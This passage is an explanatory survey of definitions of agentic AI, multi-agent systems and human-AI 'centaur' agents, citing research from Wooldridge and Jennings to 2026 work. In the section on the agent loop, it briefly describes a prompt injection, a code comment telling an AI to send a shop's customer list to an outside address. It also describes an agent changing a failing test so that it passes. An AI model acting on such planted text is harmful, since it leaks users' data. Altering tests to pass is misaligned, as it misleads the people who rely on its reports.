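# Agentic AI and Human-AI Hybrid (Centaur) Agents: Definitions, Supervision Roles and Multi-Agent Concepts

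## Agents, multi-agent systems and the origins of the two terms

In artificial intelligence, an agent is an entity that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Agentic AI does this over many steps with limited human direction. A person gives the system a goal, and it plans the steps, carries them out and adjusts as it goes. A centaur is a human and an AI who work together so closely that it makes sense to treat them as one decision-maker. The name comes from the creature of Greek myth with a man's head and torso on a horse's body. The idea of the centaur goes back to papers of the early 1960s, and in the early 1990s computer scientists were already disagreeing about what counts as an agent.

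### Agents and systems of agents

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field as it then stood, gave the definition that much later work starts from. They listed four properties that make a piece of hardware or software an agent in what they called the weak sense:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route through an empty flat has a modest amount of it.
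- Reactivity: the system perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there. A car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road is reactive.
- Proactiveness: the system takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as responding to events. The survey opens with an imagined example, in which a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, unasked, starts comparing travel options.
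- Social ability: the system interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some common language. Two calendar programs that trade proposals until they find an hour when both their owners are free have this ability.

The four-property test is fairly easy to pass. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested picturing such an agent as a kind of ordinary background process on a computer that shows the four properties. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example of an agent because it perceives the temperature and acts on it. An ordinary thermostat is a poor example under the four-property test, though, because it takes no initiative and communicates with nobody.

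Some researchers used "agent" in a stronger sense, which Wooldridge and Jennings also described, to mean a system whose designers build it, or at least think about it, in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. To address the worry that this is just anthropomorphism, Wooldridge and Jennings borrowed an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description is silly because we already have a simpler mechanical account. For a very complicated system, the mechanical account may be too long to use, and describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals may be the shortest way to predict what it will do. This argument is stronger for today's language models than for any system running in 1995.

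The two authors warned that the popularity of the word "agent" could turn it into a "noise" term. They repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI.

Autonomy is how far an agent can decide and act without another's instruction or approval, so it comes in degrees. Jennings and Wooldridge admitted in a later paper that it is hard to define. Delegation is one agent relying on another to do part of its plan, with or without an explicit agreement between them. The University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Agentic* (2025) describes an everyday case in which the writer, before moving to Spain in 1985, took some general ideas to a travel agency and relied on the staff for the rest.

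A multi-agent system consists of several agents, human or artificial, that interact while each makes its own decisions and keeps its own identity. In another scene imagined in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, a country's air-traffic control system fails in freak weather, and the systems of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to handle the affected flights. Agents can also compete, as bidders do in an auction. Botti adds the condition that no single agent can reach the overall goal alone, which fits the air-traffic example well but the auction less well. By 1996 the field was mature enough for a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, to begin issuing rules for how agents from different developers should communicate.

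When people and AI agents work alongside each other in a multi-agent system, they form a human-AI team, and each member remains a separate decision-maker. A team of one person and one AI therefore contains two agents, whereas a centaur combines the person and the AI into a single agent.

An LLM agent is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it receives. The model can only produce text, so developers wrap it in a second program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a calculator. The model writes out some reasoning and names a tool to use. The surrounding program runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. Most LLM agents also have a memory, which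 stores notes and earlier results for use later in the task.

Botti points out that an agent does not, by definition, need a language model. It can make decisions using hand-written rules or a strategy learned by trial and error. According to Botti, a language model lets an agent handle a wider range of tasks. Older agents typically worked from a fixed library of plans, whereas an LLM can break an arbitrary plain-language instruction into steps.

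### "Agentic", from psychology to software

The adjective "agentic" came into computing from psychology, where it already had several meanings, two of them nearly opposite. According to Merriam-Webster, social scientists who follow the psychologist David Bakan use it for self-seeking or self-assertive behaviour, in contrast to the "communal" behaviour that builds relationships. Stanley Milgram, whose experiments tested how far ordinary people would obey orders to hurt someone, used it for the state of feeling compelled to act on behalf of an authority.

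The meaning of "agentic" in AI is closer to that used by a third psychologist, Albert Bandura. Botti credits Bandura's 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* with popularizing the word, but Bandura cannot have coined it, since Milgram, who also used it, had died two years earlier. In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, Bandura (2007) defined being an agent as influencing "intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances" and listed four core properties of human agency. People form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out (intentionality). They set goals and anticipate the likely results of their possible actions (forethought). They hold their conduct to personal standards and regulate it to match (self-reactiveness). They also examine their own thinking, abilities and purposes, and make corrections if needed (self-reflectiveness).

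Two of Bandura's four properties, intentionality and forethought, overlap with what Wooldridge and Jennings called proactiveness. The other two, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness, have no counterpart in their weak notion of an agent, which does not require a system to have its own standards or examine its own reasoning. So a program can meet the usual definition in computing and still lack half of what Bandura meant by the term. Bandura was also writing against theories that gave the mind no agency, including connectionist models, in which thought is the activity of layered networks of simple neuron-like units. Large language models are networks of broadly that kind, so "agent" is now applied to descendants of models that Bandura contrasted with agency.

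Botti notes that AI researchers had long talked about "agents" and "agency" but rarely used the adjective "agentic". This changed from about 2023. In *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, von Csefalvay recalls that even late in 2023 the idea of language models doing things was still fairly new, and that most effort went into getting them to produce the right words. He identifies the ReAct method of Shunyu Yao and colleagues, in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, as a key step. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that chain calls to a language model together to pursue a goal, appeared in 2023, and "agentic AI" spread as a label for such systems. Botti considers it a new name for an old idea.

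The word "agentic" caught on quickly. By January 2025, Merriam-Webster described it as mainly a technical term for AI agents and their applications, and put its psychological senses second. In June 2025, the University of Richmond's columnist came across the word almost daily but could not find it in the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

Milgram's sense survives to some extent because the noun "agent" can mean either someone who acts on their own initiative or someone who acts for somebody else, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. *The word agent is ambiguous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two by whom an agent works for and how much leeway it has. An estate agent works for a client within narrow limits, a secret agent works for an organisation with wide ones, and a free agent in sport works for no one else. A reader commented under the essay that Milgram's "agentic"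 person is an agent in the second sense, an instrument of another's wishes. People who buy agentic AI usually want some of both: a system that uses its initiative in choosing the means but obeys them about the ends. The difficulty of combining the two in one system is a large part of what makes delegation to AI hard.

### The centaur

With the centaur, the idea and the word have separate histories, which meet in chess around the year 2000.

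The idea is usually traced to J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, and neither species can survive without the other. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers could be coupled as closely. He distinguished this from two existing arrangements, the "mechanically extended man", whose tools merely lengthen the arm or sharpen the eye, and the half-automated system, in which people do the jobs that engineers failed to automate and are there more to help than to be helped.

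Licklider had some informal evidence for the need. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding data, converting it to comparable form, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. But it led him to a division of labour that people still propose. Humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. Computers would do the routine work in between, test the hypotheses against data and make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action. He expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend so thoroughly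 that nobody could neatly separate them afterwards. This is the nearest he came to the modern idea of a single hybrid agent.

He expected symbiosis to be temporary because machines would probably eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. Based on an estimate from an Air Force study group, he allowed about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

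Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart went further in what he chose to study. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He argued that the thing to improve was the whole system of a trained human being together with "his artifacts, language, and methodology", since its parts affect one another. As an example, he imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer, the "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, looks up handbook data and, when the architect checks for sun glare, calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Because the architect takes all the initiative, the clerk would barely qualify as an agent by the 1995 criteria, and the pair amounts to one agent using a very good tool.

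Chess provided a public test of human-computer partnership. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov writes that he had noticed that computers were strong where humans were weak, and vice versa, and wondered how they would play as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each used a PC running chess software. Kasparov called this "Advanced Chess". The computers guarded against tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. The match ended in a 3–3 draw. Later events allowed teams of any make-up, but chess programs eventually grew so strong that humans could add little. The blog Marginal Revolution, in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), reports that software now even chooses which program's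 advice to follow.

There is little evidence that Kasparov coined the word "centaur", though writers often credit him with it too. His 2010 essay does not use it. In August 2026, members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list searched for its origin. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, found that the novelist Booth Tarkington had applied it in 1929 to racing drivers and stunt pilots, as "half-man, half-machine". He also found an American newspaper columnist warning in October 1969 against "a new centaur, half-man, half-computer". The earliest chess example in the thread is an online discussion from December 2001, in which one participant asks what "Centaur/Advanced chess" means and another explains it as man and machine "operating as one". The question implies that some players must already have been using the term. Wilton (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, concluded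 that the word did not originate in chess.

The word "centaur" moved from chess to work with generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce new text or pictures on request. Pareschi (2024), in *Beyond Human and Machine*, traces the idea from Licklider and Engelbart through chess to these systems, and argues that chatbots have made the centaur practical on a large scale. He treats "centaur", "centauric" and "centaurian" as synonyms, and there is no reason to distinguish them.

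People use each of the three terms to mean different things. In chess, a centaur was usually a human player who took a computer's advice and made the final decision. Pareschi applies the term much more broadly. He counts automated call-centre operators as centaurian systems, and accepts that a system with only human or only synthetic parts can have a centaurian character. Others use "reverse centaur" for a system in which the human helps the machine, as when an algorithm directs the work of taxi drivers. Only some of these uses fit the definition of a human and an AI acting as one decision-maker.

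The terms "supervisor" and "consultant" are just as unsettled. In one scheme for dividing work between people and AI, a supervisor sets the aims, issues directives and answers for the result, while a consultant interprets information and gives advice but does not decide. The supervisor can be a person, a set of rules, an AI or a centaur, and the consultant is usually an LLM. Engineers who study automation more often use "supervisor" for a human who watches over a machine, and developers of LLM agents often use it for a program that assigns jobs to other programs. In business, a consultant is a hired human expert, who may well carry out the work as well as advise on it.

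## What makes an AI system agentic

Like "supervisor" and "consultant", "agentic" has no settled definition. Most of the competing definitions are based on the same loop, in which a system perceives, reasons, acts and learns. Following that loop through a task makes the disagreements between them easier to judge.

### The loop on one task

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) divides an agent into four parts, which handle perception, reasoning, action and learning. If a coding agent is asked to find and fix a fault that shows an online shop's customers in Sydney the wrong delivery date, it might cycle through all four parts dozens of times.

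The agent perceives the owner's request, the shop's code and the output of the last command. This is usually too much text for the context window, the limited amount that a model can take in at once, so the program around the model selects what to include. If it leaves out the file with the time-zone settings, the model will reason as though that file did not exist. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a comment in the code might tell any AI that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address.

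In the reasoning step, the model turns the selected text into a request for one action, such as running the date tests with the clock set to Sydney time. The model can pick the wrong explanation, or pick the right tool but give it the wrong settings.

The surrounding program then checks that the agent has permission for the action and carries it out. This step changes something in the world, such as a file, and produces a report of what happened. The report can be misleading. For example, an edit that corrects the dates in Sydney but breaks them in London may produce no error message.

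In the learning step, the program adds that report to the text for the next round and may also save a note for future jobs, for instance that this shop stores all its times in London time. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this learning a myth because the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen while the agent works. What brochures describe as memory is text that software fetches from a database and gives back to the model. They are right about the mechanism, but I would not call the learning a myth.

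*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an early system called Reflexion, in which written feedback on failures improved later attempts without changing the model's weights. The system's behaviour changed with experience even though the model had learned nothing. False notes persist too, so if the shop really stores its times in Sydney time, the saved note will mislead the agent on every later job.

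Errors build up mainly because each round starts from the output of the last. A wrong guess in round three about the cause of a bug becomes part of the input to round four, and nothing marks it as a guess. The agent may then edit working code, see a test fail, and change the test so that it passes. If every step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the agent never repairs a failure, a job of 50 steps succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50) and a job of 100 steps about 37 per cent. Real agents do better than this when they notice and undo their mistakes, and worse when one mistake makes the next more likely.

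For this reason, Zhu and Cai want verification to compare the final state of the world with what the user asked for, instead of relying on the same model to judge whether it succeeded. In the shop's case, that could mean placing test orders from Sydney and London. They also warn against inferring too much from a single success. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it on every one of several attempts.

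How agentic a system is depends largely on the program around the model, which engineers call the harness. Zhu and Cai define the thing to evaluate as the combination of the model, the harness, the environment and the user or institution that delegates authority. Their best evidence for including the harness is SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave the model commands suited to it for searching, editing and testing code. The choice of commands affected results even with the same model. So it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is agentic without saying what it is connected to.

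### Agency as a matter of degree

One group of definitions treats agency as something a system can have more or less of. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, call the quantity "agenticness" and break it into four components:

- Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts such questions by subject.
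- Environmental complexity: how varied and demanding the settings are in which the system can succeed. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone.
- Adaptability: how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated system that follows rules.
- Independent execution: how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain conditions has more of it than one that always needs a driver.

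The white paper draws no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Adding tools makes a system more agentic. Web browsing, for example, helps with adaptability, and the ability to run code helps with independent execution.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, which has no counterpart in the OpenAI list, combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Total control of a simulation scores 3, the same as limited control of physical objects. A system that scores 0 on efficacy or goal complexity is not an agent on their account, because it cannot affect its surroundings or pursues no goal.

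Their four worked examples show why a single ranking would mislead. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality, because it can affect only a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, while a Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Whether the car or the chatbot counts as more agentic therefore depends on whether autonomy or generality matters more.

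The efficacy scale does not cover some settings in which today's agents do much of their work. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the outside world only through people. A coding agent that changes a live website fits none of these categories, because the site is real, the agent changes it without going through a person, and nothing physical moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as mainly mediated, while noting that it could also act more directly through other software. They describe the weightings as a first attempt that may need adjusting.

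A scale also leaves open how agentic a system must be to count as an agent. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adopts nearly the same four characteristics as the OpenAI white paper and then states that ChatGPT alone is not agentic. That may be sensible, but it requires a cut-off, and neither paper gives one. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin also argue that unreliability comes mostly from unpredictable environments combined with weak adaptability, and that autonomy may have no direct effect on it. This is hard to reconcile with the loop, because a person who approves each step can catch a wrong diagnosis before the next step relies on it, and more autonomy means fewer chances to do so.

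### Definitions that draw a line

Osmond and Jego argue that a system becomes agentic through a change of structure, when a developer puts a model in a repeating loop and lets it call tools. They call the idea that agency lies on a scale the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. By their test, an older, smaller model that can alter a database has plenty of agency, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none.

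The loop test is easy to apply and identifies a real difference between systems, but it puts an agent that can only use a calculator in the same class as one that can spend a company's money. Osmond and Jego distinguish the two by the permissions the developer has granted, which come in degrees. Their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. It also describes the system as "perceiving context" and "planning", although they criticize regulators for describing software in such human terms. The loop test is best used to decide whether a system is agentic at all, and the scales to describe the systems that pass.

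Other definitions distinguish agentic AI by the number of agents. Sapkota and colleagues use "AI agent" for a single system that performs a specific task with tools, and "agentic AI" for several specialized agents that divide up a larger goal and coordinate their work. They compare a smart thermostat, which keeps a house at a set temperature, with a smart home in which separate agents track the weather, energy prices, security and the family's schedule. When a heatwave is coming, the weather agent alerts the energy agent, which cools the house in advance while electricity is cheap.

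The paper's two categories differ reliably only in the number of agents. One of its tables lists the planning horizon of AI agents as "single-step", but its leading example of an AI agent is a version of Claude that operates a computer by choosing an action, observing the result and repeating until the task is complete.

Many later authors nonetheless include coordination between agents in their definitions. Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agentic AI*, define agentic AI as an ecosystem of agents under a central orchestrator, which assigns the work and combines the results. Inria (2026), the French computing institute, found orchestrated collaboration between agents in every definition that its Chilean centre compared. However, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) covers a wider sample of 21 scholarly works and lists fewer than half of these works as mentioning coordination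 with other agents among the attributes of agentic AI. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, require interconnected components for perception, reasoning, planning, action and learning, which a single agent can have.

Official bodies are split in the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD's) working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions. According to an accompanying OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. Osmond and Jego write that a European Commission report and the European Data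 Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, also reserve the term for systems of several agents.

New Zealand's business ministry requires only that a system perform tasks for someone by designing its own workflow and using tools to count as agentic. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office describes agentic AI as a language model combined with tools, and acknowledges that the term has no formal legal definition. The EU's AI Act does not define the term either, but its broad definition of an AI system covers agents.

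Osmond and Jego argue that defining agentic AI by the number of agents creates a safe harbour, because the definition excludes a single agent with dangerous permissions. Their concern is reasonable, since several models that only exchange messages can do less harm than one model that can move money. The safe harbour is mostly hypothetical for now, because they found no binding law that defines "agentic AI". It would become real if a legislature enacted a definition that counts agents.

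### Minimal criteria for being an agent

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) define an agent as a persistent, autonomous and context-sensitive entity that takes part in structured interaction with others. It has to continue to exist from one exchange to the next, make its own decisions, adapt to what has happened and deal with other agents by more than a fixed routine. They deliberately leave out beliefs, desires and intentions so that an observer can apply the criteria to behaviour alone. Their definition is close to Wooldridge and Jennings' weak notion of agency, with persistence added as an explicit requirement.

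*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a different minimum, with five elements. A system needs a lasting intent, perception of its situation, some appraisal of whether what it perceives matters, a choice among permitted actions, and feedback that leads it to revise what it does. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. Systems that meet the minimum can be agentic to different degrees, and some of the elements may be present only in part. A system that acts only on command can still qualify, although critics often treat waiting for a prompt as proof that a system has no agency.

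Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, use a much stricter definition. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. In their view, LLM agents only appear to have agency, which they call an "agentic facade". One argument they report is that such systems have no goals apart from the ones in their prompts. But an employee who carries out a manager's plan also has an assigned goal, and is still an agent. The argument works only if an agent must also have some goals of its own, as organisms have the goal of staying alive. That requirement may be right for biology, but it is not much use as a test for software, because neither a thermostat nor a system that can rewrite a company's code would count as an agent.

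### Four systems compared

The differences between these definitions show up when they meet particular systems. Take four:

- A chatbot that answers questions within one conversation, with no tools and no stored memory.
- A fixed chain of prompts. A program sends each customer complaint to a model three times, to classify it, draft a reply and correct the tone, always in that order.
- The shop's coding agent: one model in a loop, with access to files and tests, which keeps nothing once the job is over.
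- A personal assistant that handles someone's calendar and email for months and keeps notes on their preferences and unfinished business.

| Definition | Chatbot | Fixed chain of prompts | Coding agent | Personal assistant with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues: degree of agenticness | Low, despite a wide range of goals | Low | High within software | High |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
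| Osmond and Jego: loop with tools | Not agentic | Not agentic | Agentic | Agentic |
| Sapkota and colleagues: number of agents | Generative AI | Unclear | AI agent | AI agent |
| OECD: number of agents, scope | Probably neither | Probably neither | AI agent | AI agent |
| Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi: minimal criteria | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent only while the job lasts | Agent |

Most of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions. The exceptions are two rows of numbers that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published. The chatbot's numbers are their scores for ChatGPT-3.5, and the assistant's are their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the closest match among the systems they scored. Current models would probably score higher.

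The fixed chain takes several steps towards a goal, but it does badly under almost every definition because its developer chose the steps. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes a principle from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. If a complaint turns out to be a bomb threat, the chain will still classify it, draft a reply and correct the tone. It is unclear how Sapkota and colleagues would classify the chain, because they list "automated workflows" among the uses of AI agents but also contrast agents with scripts that follow a set workflow.

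The definitions differ in how much importance they give to memory. None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales measures it. On those scales, the coding agent and the personal assistant have nearly the same profile, differing slightly because the assistant handles a wider range of tasks. For Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, memory can determine whether a system counts as an agent at all.

Definitions that count agents give odd results when a system changes during a job. If the coding agent starts a second agent to write tests, the system moves towards "agentic AI" in the OECD's usage, although very little changes for the shop's owner. If the owner instead lets the single agent publish its changes without approval, its label stays the same, but a wrong diagnosis can now reach every customer. A definition meant to help with oversight should give more weight to the second change, and the scales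 do this better.

### Are LLM agents only scripted functions?

In 2025, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi applied their criteria to popular toolkits such as LangChain and AutoGen, which developers use to connect language models to tools and to one another. They argued that the "agents" in these toolkits are "orchestrated functions". Such a component exists for one cycle of prompt and response, has no memory, follows fixed logic and passes its input to tools without negotiation.

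The charge was fair to many products but too broad as a general claim. A language model on its own keeps no memory from one call to the next. But Zhu and Cai define an agent to include the harness, which can store information between calls. Even in 2025, toolkits varied. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi themselves credit LangGraph with persistent memory, and Sapkota and colleagues say that AutoGen's agents record intermediate results.

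By late 2026, this criticism fits the better systems poorly. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to the end of August 2026, list memory stores, checkpoints, retries and recovery procedures among the parts that working harnesses add. These let a system resume its task after an interruption. The loop is still a script, but it fixes only the cycle. The model chooses each action after seeing the last result, so two runs of the same agent on the shop's fault may take quite different routes. An agent can also ask its user to settle an ambiguity, and an open standard called Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Whether a group of such agents forms a true multi-agent system is a separate question.

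Zhu and Cai distinguish five kinds of persistence: the context of a conversation, memory of past episodes, a task record that the system can resume, a learned skill, and lasting authority to act. A system can have some of these without the others, so a yes or no is not enough to describe its persistence. For example, a personal assistant might remember that its user likes aisle seats but fail to record that the user has withdrawn its permission to buy tickets. It would then be unsafe to leave unsupervised, even though it would pass a simple memory test.

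The charge is also still true of much of what companies sell as agentic. Osmond and Jego cite a tool for writing reports on the source of clients' wealth, which the Bank of Singapore announced in October 2025. The bank credited it with "intelligent initiative", but it does nothing until a member of staff uploads documents. An agent can act on command, so waiting for documents does not by itself disqualify the tool. Whether it is agentic depends more on whether it decides what to do with the documents or follows a sequence set by its developers.

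A more durable criticism concerns reliability. In the original study of WebArena, a test that uses working copies of websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14 per cent of the tasks, while people completed 78 per cent. Later systems improved substantially, but Zhu and Cai still conclude that the growth in the range of things agents can act on is more convincing than the evidence that they finish the job, recover from mistakes and stay within their authority. They would extend an agent's permissions only as that evidence comes in. The shop's owner would then let the agent propose changes first, and publish them only after its fixes had passed outside tests.

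## How a human and an AI form a single hybrid agent

When the online shop's owner approves or rejects each of the coding agent's changes, the owner and the agent make separate decisions. In a centaur, the human and the AI are supposed to make decisions as a single agent, but it is hard to say what that requires.

### Ecosystems and organisms

In *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) compare a multi-agent system to an ecosystem and a centaur to an organism in terms of identity, boundaries and adaptation. For example, if a radiologist and a program that reads scans work as a multi-agent system, each keeps its own identity, and the hospital receives two readings of a scan that it can compare. If they form a centaur, they merge into a new composite entity that produces one reading.

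A centaur also has permeable internal boundaries, whereas the members of a multi-agent system interact through defined interfaces, such as a form with a field for the program's finding. In a centaur, the radiologist might adjust the program's settings while looking at the image, and the program might highlight regions as her attention moves. A multi-agent system adapts by rearranging the relations among its members, for instance by sending difficult scans to a second program, while a centaur adapts by changing its own parts, as when the radiologist learns which shadows the program misses and the program is updated with her corrections.

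The organ analogy conveys the general idea but is less exact than it seems. A radiologist can switch the program off and work alone, whereas a liver cannot leave the body and keep working. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi also liken centaurs to symbiosis, which is a different relationship because the partners, such as Licklider's fig tree and its insect, remain two organisms.

The same system may act as an independent agent at some times and as part of a centaur at others. For example, a company's AI might handle routine work independently but integrate closely with human experts for complex decisions. "Centaur" can therefore describe an hour of joint work between a person and an AI as well as a lasting partnership.

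### Replacing the parts of a human process

Pareschi had given a more practical account a year earlier in *Beyond Human and Machine*. He starts from a scheme that he takes from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, for how people make things such as buildings, plans and works of art. It has three parts:

- The external interface collects information about the world. A civil engineer uses surveying tools, aerial images and ground-penetrating radar to learn about a site.
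- The coding mechanism turns that information into a form that the maker can work with. The engineer produces drawings, models and diagrams.
- Internal processing uses those representations to create the result. The engineer weighs the cost and feasibility of different designs and chooses one.

If the builders then run into unexpected trouble, the engineer collects new data and goes through the parts again.

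Simon's scheme defines each part by its function, so either a human or a machine can fill it. A designer can start with an all-human process and hand over one part at a time to a machine, wholly or partly. Pareschi calls the part that interacts with the outside world the "head" and the internal processing the "body". An artist who describes a picture to an image generator is the head of a centaur, and the generator is its body. The designer needs to know only the AI's inputs and outputs.

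Because the definition is based on function and ignores where the parts came from, Pareschi is willing to call even a fully automated call-centre operator centaurian. But the scheme also fits a surveyor, a draughtsman and an engineer who divide the same job between them, and they are plainly three people. A designer can therefore use the scheme to see where a machine could go, but not to determine whether the result is one agent.

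### Monotonic and non-monotonic replacements

Pareschi uses the Liskov substitution principle, a rule from software engineering, to judge whether a replacement is safe. The rule says that when programmers write a new component as a special version of an older one, the rest of the program must still work correctly if the new component replaces the old one. The new component can have extra capabilities, but it must accept every input the old one accepted, and its outputs must meet the same requirements.

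Pareschi calls a replacement monotonic if it preserves what the replaced part did, and non-monotonic if it might not. The term comes from mathematics, where a monotonic quantity moves in only one direction. A monotonic centaur's abilities can grow but never shrink as machines take over its parts.

Pareschi's simplest monotonic case is the call centre, where software takes over both the external interface and the internal processing. Suppose a bank's telephone operator handles lost cards by listening to callers describe the problem in ordinary speech, confirming their identity, blocking the card and passing suspicious cases to a colleague with a summary. Software that replaces the operator has to accept the same range of calls, including those from people who are crying or reporting two cards at once, and write summaries good enough for the colleague to act on. The replacement is monotonic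 if it does all this and also answers at 3 a.m., but not if it blocks cards faster and garbles the summaries. Pareschi thinks the principle is easy to enforce in call centres because the conversations are highly structured.

Pareschi's non-monotonic case is art made with a text-to-image generator. At first the artist looks at the world and writes the prompts, and the generator handles only the internal processing. He counts this stage as monotonic because a person still makes sure that the images match what they are meant to respond to. The designer then adds a second program that describes pictures in words, and these descriptions become the prompts. For the closed-down shop where her father worked, the artist might have asked for an image of waiting, while the program might produce "shop with metal shutter, grey street". The new system can generate images that the artist would never have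 thought of, but it may have lost her personal way of seeing.

Some designs bring the person back in after the software has generated its output. In the CreatiChain system, software generates prompts and images from structured vocabularies of a subject. The results are unpredictable, as is usual for generated content, and a human creator then selects, changes and develops them.

The distinction is difficult to apply mainly because Liskov's rule needs a specification, and most human jobs do not have one. Pareschi's leading monotonic example is a trading system in which a trader sets the initial strategy and neural networks keep adjusting it as the market changes. He counts it as monotonic because the adjustments preserve the strategy's function, but whether they do depends on what the trader contributed. A network that alters the strategy's rules during the day does not preserve the trader's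 contribution if it was those rules, but may preserve it if it was a target for profit at an acceptable risk. The same doubt applies to the first stage of the art example, since a generator does not do what a painter's hand did. A designer would have to write down what the human part is for before the label meant much.

Pareschi reasonably prefers monotonic designs for medicine, law and infrastructure, where other people rely on predictable results. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest, while the dispatcher still decides what to do. He would allow non-monotonic designs in art. He also warns that a monotonic system can become non-monotonic as it develops. He treats whether to keep a human at all as a separate choice, which depends on whether the system is open to a constant flow of outside influences, like art,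 or closed, like chess.

### An AI that plans around its human partner

Neither the biological analogy nor Simon's scheme specifies how a centaur reaches a particular decision. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, do so mathematically. They describe a centaur as "two agents acting as one", which outsiders see as a single entity. They set two requirements: the AI must be able to learn how the human makes decisions, and the rules must never take an option away from the human. Each round has four steps:

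1. The machine proposes an action, aₘ.
2. The human sees the proposal and chooses a response, aₕ. This is either "noop" (no operation), which lets the proposal through, or some other action, which overrides it.
3. The centaur carries out a single action, a. If aₕ = noop, then a = aₘ. Otherwise a = aₕ.
4. After an override, the human pays a cost, cₕ, and the machine pays a cost, cₘ.

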